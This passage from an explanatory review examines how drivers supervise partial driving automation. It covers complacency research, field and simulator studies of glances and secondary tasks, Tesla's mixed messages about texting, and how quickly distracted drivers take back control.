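With either of the failure rates used in 1993, the best policy is to look every ten seconds. When failures are rare enough, the best policy is not to look at all. On these assumptions, a rate in between, such as looking half as often, is never best, because each extra look, up to one every ten seconds, adds the same chance of catching a failure.

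Bagheri and Jamieson built a much fuller model of this kind to judge their participants' eye movements. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they report that the best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain these participants' poor performance.

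The improvement is evidence against the idea that good experience gradually made these people careless. It is weaker evidence that they weren't complacent as Moray defined it. If the best strategy was the same for everyone, people whose automation was reliable had no good reason to leave the longest gaps between looks, and they probably looked less often than an ideal observer would. That judgment depends largely on how much weight the model gives a missed failure relative to lost performance on other tasks. If the weight is low enough, the best choice is not to look.

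People also use automation less well than an ideal observer in other settings. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared how well people made judgements using an imperfect computer aid with the best performance possible using it. It found that the aid helped them, but that they still used it very inefficiently, however it expressed its advice. The participants judged single cases rather than keeping a long watch, but the results are a reason not to assume that people who rarely check automation have worked out the best time to look.

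### Glances at the road

This example uses assumed numbers to show how glancing away from the road causes drivers to miss hazards. A driver supervising partial automation must notice each hazard within $W$ seconds after it appears, and needs to look at the road for $r$ seconds without a break to recognise it. The driver alternates off-road glances of $L$ seconds with on-road glances of $R$ seconds. Hazards appear at random, and the automation handles none of them.

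The worst time for a hazard to appear is just under $r$ seconds before the driver looks away. The driver has too little time to recognise it, looks away for $L$ seconds, and then needs another $r$ seconds after looking back. That takes almost $L + 2r$ seconds in all. If $W$ is at least that long, the driver catches every hazard. If not, each cycle of looking away and back includes a period of $L + 2r - W$ seconds in which a new hazard will go unnoticed until too late. As long as $R$ and $W$ are both at least $r$, the chance of a miss is therefore

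$$p = \frac{\max(0,\; L + 2r - W)}{L + R}$$

If $R$ is shorter than $r$, the driver never looks for long enough and misses every hazard. With $W = 3$ and $r = 1$, some possible patterns are:

| Off-road glance ($L$) | On-road glance ($R$) | Time with eyes off the road | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 s | 33% | 0% |
| 2 s | 2 s | 50% | 25% |
| 4 s | 2 s | 67% | 50% |
| 4 s | 8 s | 33% | 25% |
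| 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 38% | 100% |

The driver in the top row and the one who looks away for four seconds and back for eight both look away a third of the time, but only the second misses hazards. The total time someone spends looking at a phone is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The driver in the bottom row watches the road most of the time, but each look is too short to be useful.

The disciplined driver in the top row seems able to look away safely, but that depends on how much time hazards allow. If hazards have to be noticed within two seconds instead of three, the same driver misses a third of them. Drivers choose how long they glance away but have little control over how suddenly a lorry ahead will change lanes and reveal a stopped car.

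Real drivers don't alternate so regularly. They may stop looking away when traffic gets heavier, and movement at the edge of their vision may bring their eyes back early, so the formula could overstate the misses. It could also understate them, because it assumes that a driver who looks at the road for $r$ seconds always recognises the hazard. A driver still thinking about a message may need longer, or may not notice the hazard at all.

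### Whose risk it is

A driver can miss a quarter of hazards and still be acting in their own interest. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, Jokinen and colleagues (2021) model a driver who switches between the road and a task inside the car as well as their limited attention and uncertain knowledge allow. The model gives no reason to think that the best way of switching is safe. Which way is best also depends on what the driver wants to avoid.

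Let $\lambda$ be the number of hazards per hour that the automation fails to handle, $p$ the chance that the driver misses one, and $b$ the benefit of an hour of looking away. Leaving other people out of it, looking away pays if

$$b > \lambda\, p\, C_{\text{driver}}$$

where $C_{\text{driver}}$ is the average cost of a missed hazard to the driver. Counting everyone, it pays only if

$$b > \lambda\, p\,(C_{\text{driver}} + C_{\text{others}})$$

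Suppose the automation leaves one hazard every 10,000 hours for the driver to handle, and a driver who repeatedly looks away for two seconds and back for two misses a quarter of these hazards, or one every 40,000 hours. If each miss costs the driver £50,000 on average and costs other people the same, an hour of driving this way costs the driver an average of £1.25 and everyone together £2.50. A driver who would pay £2 to spend that hour on their messages gains by looking away, even though the total cost is more than £2. The amounts are invented, but wherever other people bear part of the risk, some benefits will outweigh the driver's share of it but not the whole.

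Weighing the total harms and benefits also doesn't settle what risk other people should accept. The driver gets all the benefit of looking away, while a person in a stopped car ahead gets none and never agreed to the risk. A reasonable reply is that people already accept much the same from ordinary drivers, and would be better off if a self-steering car with an inattentive supervisor crashed less often than an attentive person driving by hand. That argument needs evidence about crashes, and the same car might be safer still with an attentive supervisor.

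### What the supervisor can know about failures

These calculations assume the failure rate is known, but a driver usually has only personal experience to go on. A driver who commutes for two hours a day might go about a year, or 500 hours, without a failure. If the rate is one failure in 10,000 hours, about 95% of drivers would have a clean record after 500 hours. If it is one in 1,000 hours, about 61% still would. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, and at the higher rate looking away costs the driver £12.50 an hour, far more than the £2 an hour the driver gains from it.

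More generally, after $n$ hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per hour. At that rate, one driver in twenty would have an equally clean record. After 500 hours without a failure, a rate of one failure every 167 hours is still just about plausible. The record may also overstate the car's reliability, since a driver who is reading may never learn of a failure that the car corrects by itself.

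Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how people's reliance on automation develops with experience. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The aid's failures affected their reliance on it more than good experience did. This is a sensible way to learn about rare events, because one failure gives much more information about the failure rate than another hour without one.

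Looking away is a problem for people who have not yet seen the automation fail. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies with similar tasks in which between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of them had not checked the diagnosis properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its advice unchecked. However, a few participants followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had looked at all the information they needed, so an ideal rate of looking would not have helped them.

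*Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on computer decision aids, found that people often thought the aids were less reliable than they were, which should make them check too much. False alarms also reduced their trust more than misses did. That is a problem for systems like the Houston driver's cruise control, which Ford designed to avoid false alarms even though this meant more misses, because drivers get fewer of the errors that would make them wary.

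That cruise control also shows why an overall failure rate can mislead. A driver might correctly judge that the car handles nearly everything on a motorway, but the system is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, so its reliability for those is zero. Drivers could not infer this limit from uneventful commutes, but Ford knew about it. Carmakers can also collect records from thousands of cars, so they can judge much better than any driver how often the automation fails and in what conditions.

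### Whether complacency is a scientific concept

Some critics think the term "complacency" should be dropped. Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in 2004, argued that several popular ideas about people and automation are folk models, meaning everyday labels that sound like explanations. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that such models replace one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into something measurable, and that no evidence could prove them wrong. For example, it would be circular to say that a crew missed a warning because the crew was complacent if the missed warning were the only evidence of complacency.

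In their 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related ideas: situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), mental workload, and trust in automation. They argued that researchers had measured each of them in several ways, some of which did not depend on how well the person performed, and had used them to make predictions that could be proved wrong. Complacency was not one of the three, so its critics could accept the reply and still object to the term.

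The idea of complacency can pass the same test when researchers measure the gaps between looks instead of counting misses, as Bagheri and Jamieson did. Their results also show that evidence can count against the idea. But outside simple laboratory tasks, researchers still lack an agreed standard for how often people should look. Without one, they can show that one group looks less than another, but not that either looks too little.

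The main laboratory findings also follow from a fairly simple mechanism. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built from networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying the automation's reliability, making the task more complex and returning control to the person from time to time. This is modest support, because reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones. But such a network has no self-satisfaction, which suggests that the pattern is real and that the word "complacency" is misleading about its cause.

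The critics have a stronger case in accident investigations, because usually nobody has recorded where the person looked or worked out how often they should have looked. Aerossurance describes a proposal by the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to ask instead whether people perceived the risk and, if they did, why they accepted it. The remedy depends on the answer. A driver who is unaware that the car does not respond to stationary vehicles needs to be told, while one who knows and reads messages anyway needs a stronger reason to stop reading them.

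In 2015, a train nearly hit a group of track workers near Doncaster. They had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could safely do the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the more useful explanation is that they had judged a rare danger from one uneventful walk.

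## What drivers do while partial automation is driving

In most of the gauge experiments, researchers chose people's other tasks and told them how important each one was, whereas drivers decide both for themselves. If people take attention from reliable automation rather than from their other tasks, drivers should do other things more often, or look away for longer while doing them, when the car is steering itself than when they drive by hand. Researchers have looked for this by fitting cars with cameras and recording people on ordinary journeys.

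### A month in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, ran one of the most detailed field studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on the study, in which 29 people in the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, kept it in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel for long.

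The researchers asked people to drive the Volvo as they would their own car. Analysts then used the video to measure how much of the time drivers were using a phone or the car's controls by hand, eating, grooming themselves, or reaching for things. They included only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after a June 2017 update, which seemed to keep the automatic steering on through more curves and past more exits. Group C drove after a July 2018 update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The percentages below are the share of driving time each group spent on these visual-manual activities.

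| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist on than without it, which is true of the last two weeks but not of the first two, when groups A and B did them less often with it on. Over the whole month, weighting the percentages by hours driven gives about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% by hand for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B.

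Groups A and B also used Pilot Assist very little. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, or roughly nine minutes of activity among ten people. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and the like, and drivers spent only 1.3% of the time on phones or the car's controls. One driver eating for several minutes could have produced much of the difference.

Group C provides better evidence, with almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist. In the first two weeks, the odds that a driver was doing one of these activities were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist on as when driving by hand. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.10 to 4.58. Each spell of activity also lasted about 19 seconds on average with Pilot Assist on, compared with 10 seconds by hand. In the last two weeks, the odds ratio fell to 1.34, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.59, so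 there may have been no difference by then. The ratio fell partly because group C had started doing more of these activities while driving by hand as well.

It isn't clear why group C differed from the others from the start. The researchers had recruited its members based on how far they drove on highways, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits more and its limits less. Either difference could matter as much as the software. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues, who had not expected this result, suggest that people who drive a lot in conditions that suit the system may relax sooner.

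Group C's figure of about a third also doesn't measure how long its drivers looked away. Most of their activity with Pilot Assist on involved a phone or the car's controls, but they handled the phone as if typing less than 1% of the time. Across all their driving, the most common activity was holding a phone, at 9%. Someone holding a phone is more likely to look at it, but may still be watching the road.

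IIHS's earlier field trial provides little independent support, because its ten Volvo drivers were group A. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that these drivers became more likely to be disengaged the longer they used Pilot Assist. IIHS had announced the trial in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), but later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage. In the corrected data, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Those signs included taking both hands off the wheel, which is only weak evidence that a driver has stopped watching the road.

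### Why drivers who use automation may differ anyway

Even if drivers behaved very differently in automated and manual driving, that would not show that automation caused the difference. Drivers tend to switch automation on where driving is easy, and they probably pick up their phones in the same places. Some may also switch automation on so they can use their phones.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose a driver's commute has 60 minutes of easy road and 40 minutes of difficult road. The driver texts for 10% of the time on easy road and 2% of the time on difficult road, whether or not the car is steering itself. On most days the driver uses automation for 50 of the easy minutes and 10 of the difficult ones.

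| | Easy road | Difficult road | Share of time texting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 50 min | 10 min | 8.7% |
| Driving by hand on the same day | 10 min | 30 min | 4.0% |
| A whole day without automation | 60 min | 40 min | 6.8% |

This driver appears to text twice as much with automation on, although automation has no effect on texting. Comparing the automated minutes with a whole day of manual driving reduces the false effect but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires comparing all the driving on days when automation was available with all the driving on days when it was not, and the texting rate is 6.8% in both cases.

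If drivers switch automation on in order to text, its effect depends on whether they would have texted without it. Automation adds texting if they would otherwise have waited until they got home, but if they would have texted anyway, it only moves the texting to times when the car can steer, which may even be safer.

The Volvo study reduces this problem by comparing drivers with themselves and leaving out slow roads, but it does not control for when they chose to use Pilot Assist. Group C provides a rough check, because its drivers also drove for nearly 16 hours with adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed but leaves the driver to steer. They probably chose easy stretches for that too, yet they spent only 18% to 19% of the time on visual-manual activities, about the same as when driving by hand. This suggests that easy roads don't explain all of the difference with Pilot Assist,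 and that having to steer may hold a driver's attention. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite similar evidence from Llaneras and others, in which people paid less attention to the road with several automated systems than with simpler ones. The check is not conclusive, though, because a group C driver who wanted both hands free to eat had an obvious reason to choose Pilot Assist over cruise control.

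### One day a week without automation

The best attempt to deal with drivers' choices is *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues. Thirty people who had never used Level 2 automation each commuted in one of five cars for six to eight weeks on interstates around Salt Lake City. The cars were a 2017 Tesla Model S, a 2018 Tesla Model 3, a 2018 Volvo XC90, a 2019 Nissan Rogue and a 2018 Cadillac CT6. The researchers told the drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, then coded the video from that day and from another day with similar weather.

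The analysts covered the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on, so that it would not influence how they classified drivers' activities. They recorded texting, phone calls, listening to the radio, navigation and watching or handling video. They coded 297 hours of driving, including 124 hours with automation on.

Cooper and colleagues found that drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, which is the comparison most field studies make. Compared with control days without automation, the only clear increase was in listening to the radio, which the researchers do not consider a significant safety concern. Visible signs of tiredness were also more common with automation on than during chosen manual driving, but not clearly more common than on the control days.

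For texting and several other measures, the average on control days fell between the averages for automated driving and for manual driving by choice. The invented commute produces the same pattern, and Cooper and colleagues propose much the same explanation. Drivers used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, and they may also have put off other tasks at those times. The researchers cite earlier work by Fitch and others, who found that people did fewer secondary tasks as driving became more demanding.

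The comparison with control days is probably still slightly biased towards finding an effect of automation, because drivers chose which stretches to automate, while the control days include all their driving. That makes it more striking that texting did not clearly increase. But average texting was somewhat higher with automation on, and with thirty people the study could have missed a moderate increase. The drivers also knew they were on camera and had agreed to obey the law, so they may have texted less than usual in every condition.

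Cooper and colleagues also classified behaviour differently from the Volvo study, which may explain some of the disagreement. They counted eating and drinking as fidgeting rather than as secondary tasks, so group B's increase would hardly have appeared in their figures. Neither study's main measures show how long drivers looked away. A driver could read as many messages with automation on as with it off, but look at each one for longer when it is on.

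### Growing bolder, or just settling in

In a report on two naturalistic driving studies (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2019), researchers at Virginia Tech proposed that drivers go through phases with these systems. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, drivers are cautious while they learn what the automation can do, then become more willing to do other tasks. Groups A and B in the Volvo study fit this description, but group C did other tasks from the start.

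Some of the change over time may be unrelated to automation. Cooper and colleagues found that people used their phones more with each week of the study, and this rise did not depend on whether automation was on. Texting had been unusually rare in the first week. People driving an unfamiliar car with a camera pointed at them may need a few days before they behave normally. Researchers who recorded only automated driving could easily mistake this adjustment for growing trust in the automation.

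Among drivers who received warnings, the warnings became more frequent as the weeks passed, which is harder to explain this way. In all the cars except the Cadillac, a warning meant that the driver had not put enough force on the steering wheel. Some drivers rarely saw one, while others got nearly two a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence by touching the wheel. Cooper and colleagues suggest that drivers were learning the system's limits. That may be right, but the increase in warnings also means that drivers were holding the wheel less firmly, or less often, than the makers intended.

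The finding that drivers adjust to traffic is encouraging because it means they still think about the road when using automation. But this adjustment only protects them from dangers that make the road look difficult. An almost empty motorway at night looks easy, but the Houston driver's cruise control was designed not to slow for some stationary cars at motorway speeds. A driver who waits for easy stretches to deal with messages could be doing so where that limit matters most.

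### How long drivers look away

Studies that record where drivers look come closer to measuring attention to the road. For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (2019), Gaspar and Carney recorded ten people who drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their usual commute along a busy interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel.

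Drivers took longer single glances away from the road with Autopilot on. When they glanced away several times in quick succession, the longest total time they spent looking away was also greater. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to take occasional very long looks away from the road.

An average can hide long glances, which matter most. A driver who looks away nine times for 0.7 seconds and once for 3.7 seconds has the same average as one who looks away ten times for one second. Under the assumptions of the earlier glance example, only the first driver would risk missing a hazard.

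Drivers also looked at the road less with automation on in other studies. In one by Morando and others, cited by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, drivers watched the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with partial automation. In *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, Noble and colleagues used recordings of 19 drivers from a larger study in Virginia to compare driving with automation on and driving with it available but switched off. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with it on. This comparison excludes roads where the automation would not have worked, but drivers still chose when to switch it on.

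None of these glance studies included a randomly chosen day without automation, so easy roads may account for part of the difference. Some glances away from the road are also part of supervising, because the driver has to check the instrument panel occasionally to see whether the automation is still on.

To judge how much automation changes the risk from glances, researchers first need to know what drivers' glances normally look like. Morando and colleagues (2021) tried to provide this baseline in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. They built a statistical model of how long each glance lasted and where the driver looked next, using 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in ordinary highway driving, with no emergency. The model reproduced the observed pattern. But a driver about to take over by choice has a reason to look at the road,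 so glances around those moments may not represent the middle of a long automated stretch.

The Teslas in these studies also monitored drivers less closely than newer ones. According to IIHS, even a 2020 Model 3 relied entirely on a steering-wheel sensor when it did its research with MIT, and drivers in that research soon learned to keep the car's reminders from escalating. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot, and its cars can now use a cabin camera to detect a phone in the driver's hand. Drivers in a current Tesla may therefore take fewer long glances than Gaspar and Carney's commuters did, but studies of the older cars can't show whether they do.

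### When the experimenter switches the automation on

In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation is on, so drivers' choices about when to use it don't affect the comparison. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive along a straight, quiet highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, in an order that varied between participants. Each drive included ten billboards showing familiar brands. Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a surprise test of which brands they had seen.

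Drivers seemed to take in more of what was beside the road when the car was steering itself. They were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later, whereas in the experiment by Strayer and others, phone conversations had made people recognise fewer. Towards the end of the automated drive, they looked at the billboards less but did not recognise fewer of them.

This is fairly good evidence that automation itself changes what people attend to, at least for ten minutes in a simulator. None of the drivers had a phone or any other assigned task, yet some of the attention that automation freed went to advertisements. Jalal Eddine and colleagues think this would make people worse at supervising the car. Their experiment doesn't show that, because drivers never had to catch an automation failure. Reading a billboard may do little harm on a straight road with no car ahead.

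Cai and colleagues simulated Level 3 automation, but required drivers to stay focused on driving and respond to takeover requests while the car drove itself. They gave the drivers no other task. Thirty-four people drove both by hand and with automation on country roads, through roadworks and in motorway traffic. A tablet beside them showed the speed limit, what lay ahead and how well the car could sense its surroundings.

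The share of time people spent looking at the tablet was about 1.6 times as large with automation on as when they drove by hand, and the share spent looking at the speedometer was about a third as large. The share spent looking outside did not differ significantly. Cai and colleagues also cite a study by Pipkorn and others in which drivers did have other tasks. Those drivers directed about 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75% when driving by hand.

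These figures suggest that automation alone may not draw drivers' eyes away from the road much, but that it makes them readier to look at whatever else is available. This reading is tentative because the two studies differed in many other ways. Cai and colleagues also required their drivers to stay focused on driving, which may itself have kept their eyes on the road.

### Hands-free systems

Field studies provide much less evidence about hands-free driving. Drivers using Pilot Assist were supposed to hold the wheel, and only one of Cooper and colleagues' thirty drivers had the Cadillac, whose Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving and warns people who look away from the road. Data from one driver can't show whether such systems lead people to do more secondary tasks or fewer.

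Drivers who never have to touch the wheel can pick up a phone more easily, and they lose one reminder that they are responsible for the car. But a system that monitors their eyes may interrupt a long look at a message, which a steering-wheel sensor cannot do. People in hands-free cars could therefore pick up a phone more often, but look at it for less time, than findings from the 2017 Volvo suggest.

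### What Tesla tells drivers about phones

Most carmakers tell Level 2 drivers to keep watching the road. Tesla's instructions are similar, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has contradicted them. *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was nearly comfortable letting people text and drive. He called this the "killer" application because people really want to do it. He expected Tesla to allow it within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics.

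In December, someone on X asked Musk whether drivers could text while using the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving was illegal in nearly every US state. Tesla also told drivers in the Model Y owner's manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, and warned that the car would display a message if its camera detected one.

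Tesla's written position has remained stricter. In a footnote to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), a July post about a 93-year-old owner, the company tells drivers to remain attentive and ready to take over at any time, and that the vehicle is not autonomous. Accounts conflict on whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Rogelberg writes that Full Self-Driving does not require it, while CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla has said both of its systems need fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

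A driver who hears Musk's answer could reasonably conclude that the written warnings are there for legal reasons. No study has measured whether his remarks changed what Tesla drivers do. But some drivers already have a reason to look away, because they have driven for months without incident. Now they also have encouragement from the head of the company that made their car, who presumably knows far more about its failures than they do.

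Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, told Rogelberg that encouraging people to text would make existing safety assessments of the technology inapplicable, because those assessments depend on the driver still being involved. Her objection applies to Musk's plan to decide by looking at safety statistics. Suppose a car fails to handle one hazard in every 10,000 hours, attentive drivers catch 95% of those hazards, and each one they miss leads to a crash. The car would crash once every 200,000 hours. If drivers who are texting catch only 60%, it would crash once every 25,000 hours, eight times as often. A safety record set with attentive drivers measures the car and its supervisor together, so it cannot show that the supervisor is unnecessary.

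Tesla could reply that the statistics already include some inattentive supervision, because some of its drivers text, and that Musk's answer depended on traffic. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers already seem to adjust for traffic in a similar way. To know whether that adjustment is enough, Tesla would need to compare crashes and near misses in similar traffic between drivers who were looking at the road and drivers who were not. Its cabin cameras might make that possible.

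Some drivers go well beyond a quick message. CNA reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News investigation when he asked the US transport secretary to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. The investigation had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that the cars' safeguards can fail to keep a driver awake, but not how often this happens, because people film and share the most alarming cases and nobody counts the uneventful journeys.

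They also do not show that automation put these people to sleep. Cooper and colleagues point out that a driver who dozes off while the car is steering might also have dozed off in an ordinary car and left the road. In that case the automation may have prevented a crash, although a sleeping driver could not take over if it failed.

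## Taking back control after doing something else

A driver who is awake but busy with something else can still take over from the car if there is enough time. The argument that secondary tasks make supervision worse assumed that many automation failures come without an alarm and leave little time to respond. How far that argument holds depends on how long a takeover takes and whether anything prompts the driver to start one.

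### The steps of a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, break a takeover into stages of perceiving, thinking, deciding, getting ready to move and acting. For a driver who has been looking at a phone, that means roughly the following:

1. noticing a takeover request, or the hazard itself;
2. looking up at the road;
3. putting the phone down and moving hands and feet to the controls;
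4. working out what is happening;
5. choosing whether to brake, steer or do nothing;
6. doing it.

Some of these steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while they look around. Gold and Bengler (2014) timed some of them in drivers who had five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. Those with seven seconds looked after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds.

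Different secondary tasks delay different steps in taking back control. Reading delays looking up at the road, and holding something delays reaching for the wheel. A hands-free call delays neither, but according to the bottleneck theory it can delay deciding what to do. A driver who has been looking away from the road also needs longer to work out what is happening on it.

Takeover time is the time from the request to take over, or from the event itself if there is no request, to the driver's first control action. It includes the time to reach the controls, but not necessarily the time to understand the scene. A driver who brakes before working out why will have a short takeover time but may take over badly.

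### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a fully distracted driver needs. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over. Every so often the participants did a visual search task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console.

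After about fourteen minutes, while the drivers were busy with the task, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking their own lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crash and half were seven. They could stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty.

With five seconds, drivers who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds, and those who steered did so after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. The drivers with less time acted sooner but not better. Three of the 15 drivers analysed in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lane looked over their shoulder first, so some could have hit a car in the blind spot if there had been one.

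A separate group drove the same road by hand, with no secondary task and no warning tone. In the five-second version, they began to act after about 1.2 seconds (leaving out one driver who had moved before the crash was visible), and they moved over far more smoothly than the distracted drivers. The car's peak acceleration, from braking and swerving combined, averaged 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers and 6.8 m/s² for the distracted drivers. In the seven-second version, the averages were 1.8 and 5.7 m/s². On average, the distracted drivers given seven seconds still braked and swerved harder than the manual drivers given five.

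Gold and colleagues call these automation effects, but the people driving by hand had neither automation nor a tablet, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each. Separating the two would have required another group who sat in the self-driving car and watched the road. The groups were also small, and only five people drove by hand in the five-second version after the researchers excluded some of the data.

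### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the secondary task, because it compares conditions within the same study that differ in only one respect. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used simulators, and only five used real cars. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

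These are some of the differences within studies:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Having eyes closed, compared with staying alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Having more time before the limit is reached | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
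| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |

The figure for closed eyes comes from five or fewer studies, so it is less certain than the others.

A driver at 120 km/h covers about 44 metres in 1.33 seconds and about 10 metres in 0.29 seconds. The gap suggests that much of the delay from a phone comes from having to put it down rather than from having looked at it. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the fixed screen, but with groups of that size they could easily have missed a real one.

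When Zhang and colleagues combined all the studies in one statistical model, visual tasks and handheld devices were associated with slower takeovers, but listening tasks and mentally demanding ones were not. Multiple-resource theory predicts this pattern if most of the delay comes from the eyes and hands. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that a difficult conversation leaves the driver unable to decide, although a bottleneck delay of a tenth of a second would be easy to miss among differences this large.

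The oddest result in the table is that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, since a later deadline doesn't make them less able to act. They probably use some of the extra time to look around, finish a sentence or take it easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for more research on the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to. An experimenter who shouts "now" measures something closer to how fast they can. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review which found that drivers under no time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what they were doing.

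An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well within a seven-second warning, but it doesn't show how long the drivers most likely to crash took. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well.

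### Conversation, memory and the kind of hazard

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people took over while thinking about something else. Each of 38 drivers in a simulator went through six takeovers, all announced by a spoken request. In half, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other half, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked a lane. The drivers had been doing nothing else, chatting, or doing a "2-back" task, in which a person listens to a series of items and compares each one with the item two before it.

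The type of hazard affected drivers' responses much more than the task did. Drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds for the vehicle, and they braked harder and more unevenly for the pedestrian. Neither talking nor the memory task significantly changed how long the manoeuvre took, how fast the car went during it, or how hard the driver braked on average.

The result supports the view that spoken tasks do limited harm when a request tells the driver to stop and take over. But Azimi and colleagues started timing at the driver's first control action, so their figures exclude any delay in noticing the request or getting ready. They also did not test a visual or handheld task. Drivers rated takeovers with the 2-back task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, so the task may not have burdened them as intended. Part of the difference between hazards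 may simply reflect the manoeuvres involved, since a driver who waits for a pedestrian takes longer to clear the scene than one who steers round a parked car.

In an earlier experiment, Körber and others timed drivers from the takeover request, varying the amount of traffic and having some drivers talk on the phone. Averaged over younger and older drivers, the conversation added about 0.15 seconds to takeover time, and dense traffic added nearly a second compared with light traffic. Drivers in dense traffic have more to understand before they can safely change lanes, so they need more warning than drivers on an empty road, whether or not they are on the phone.

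### How much warning is enough

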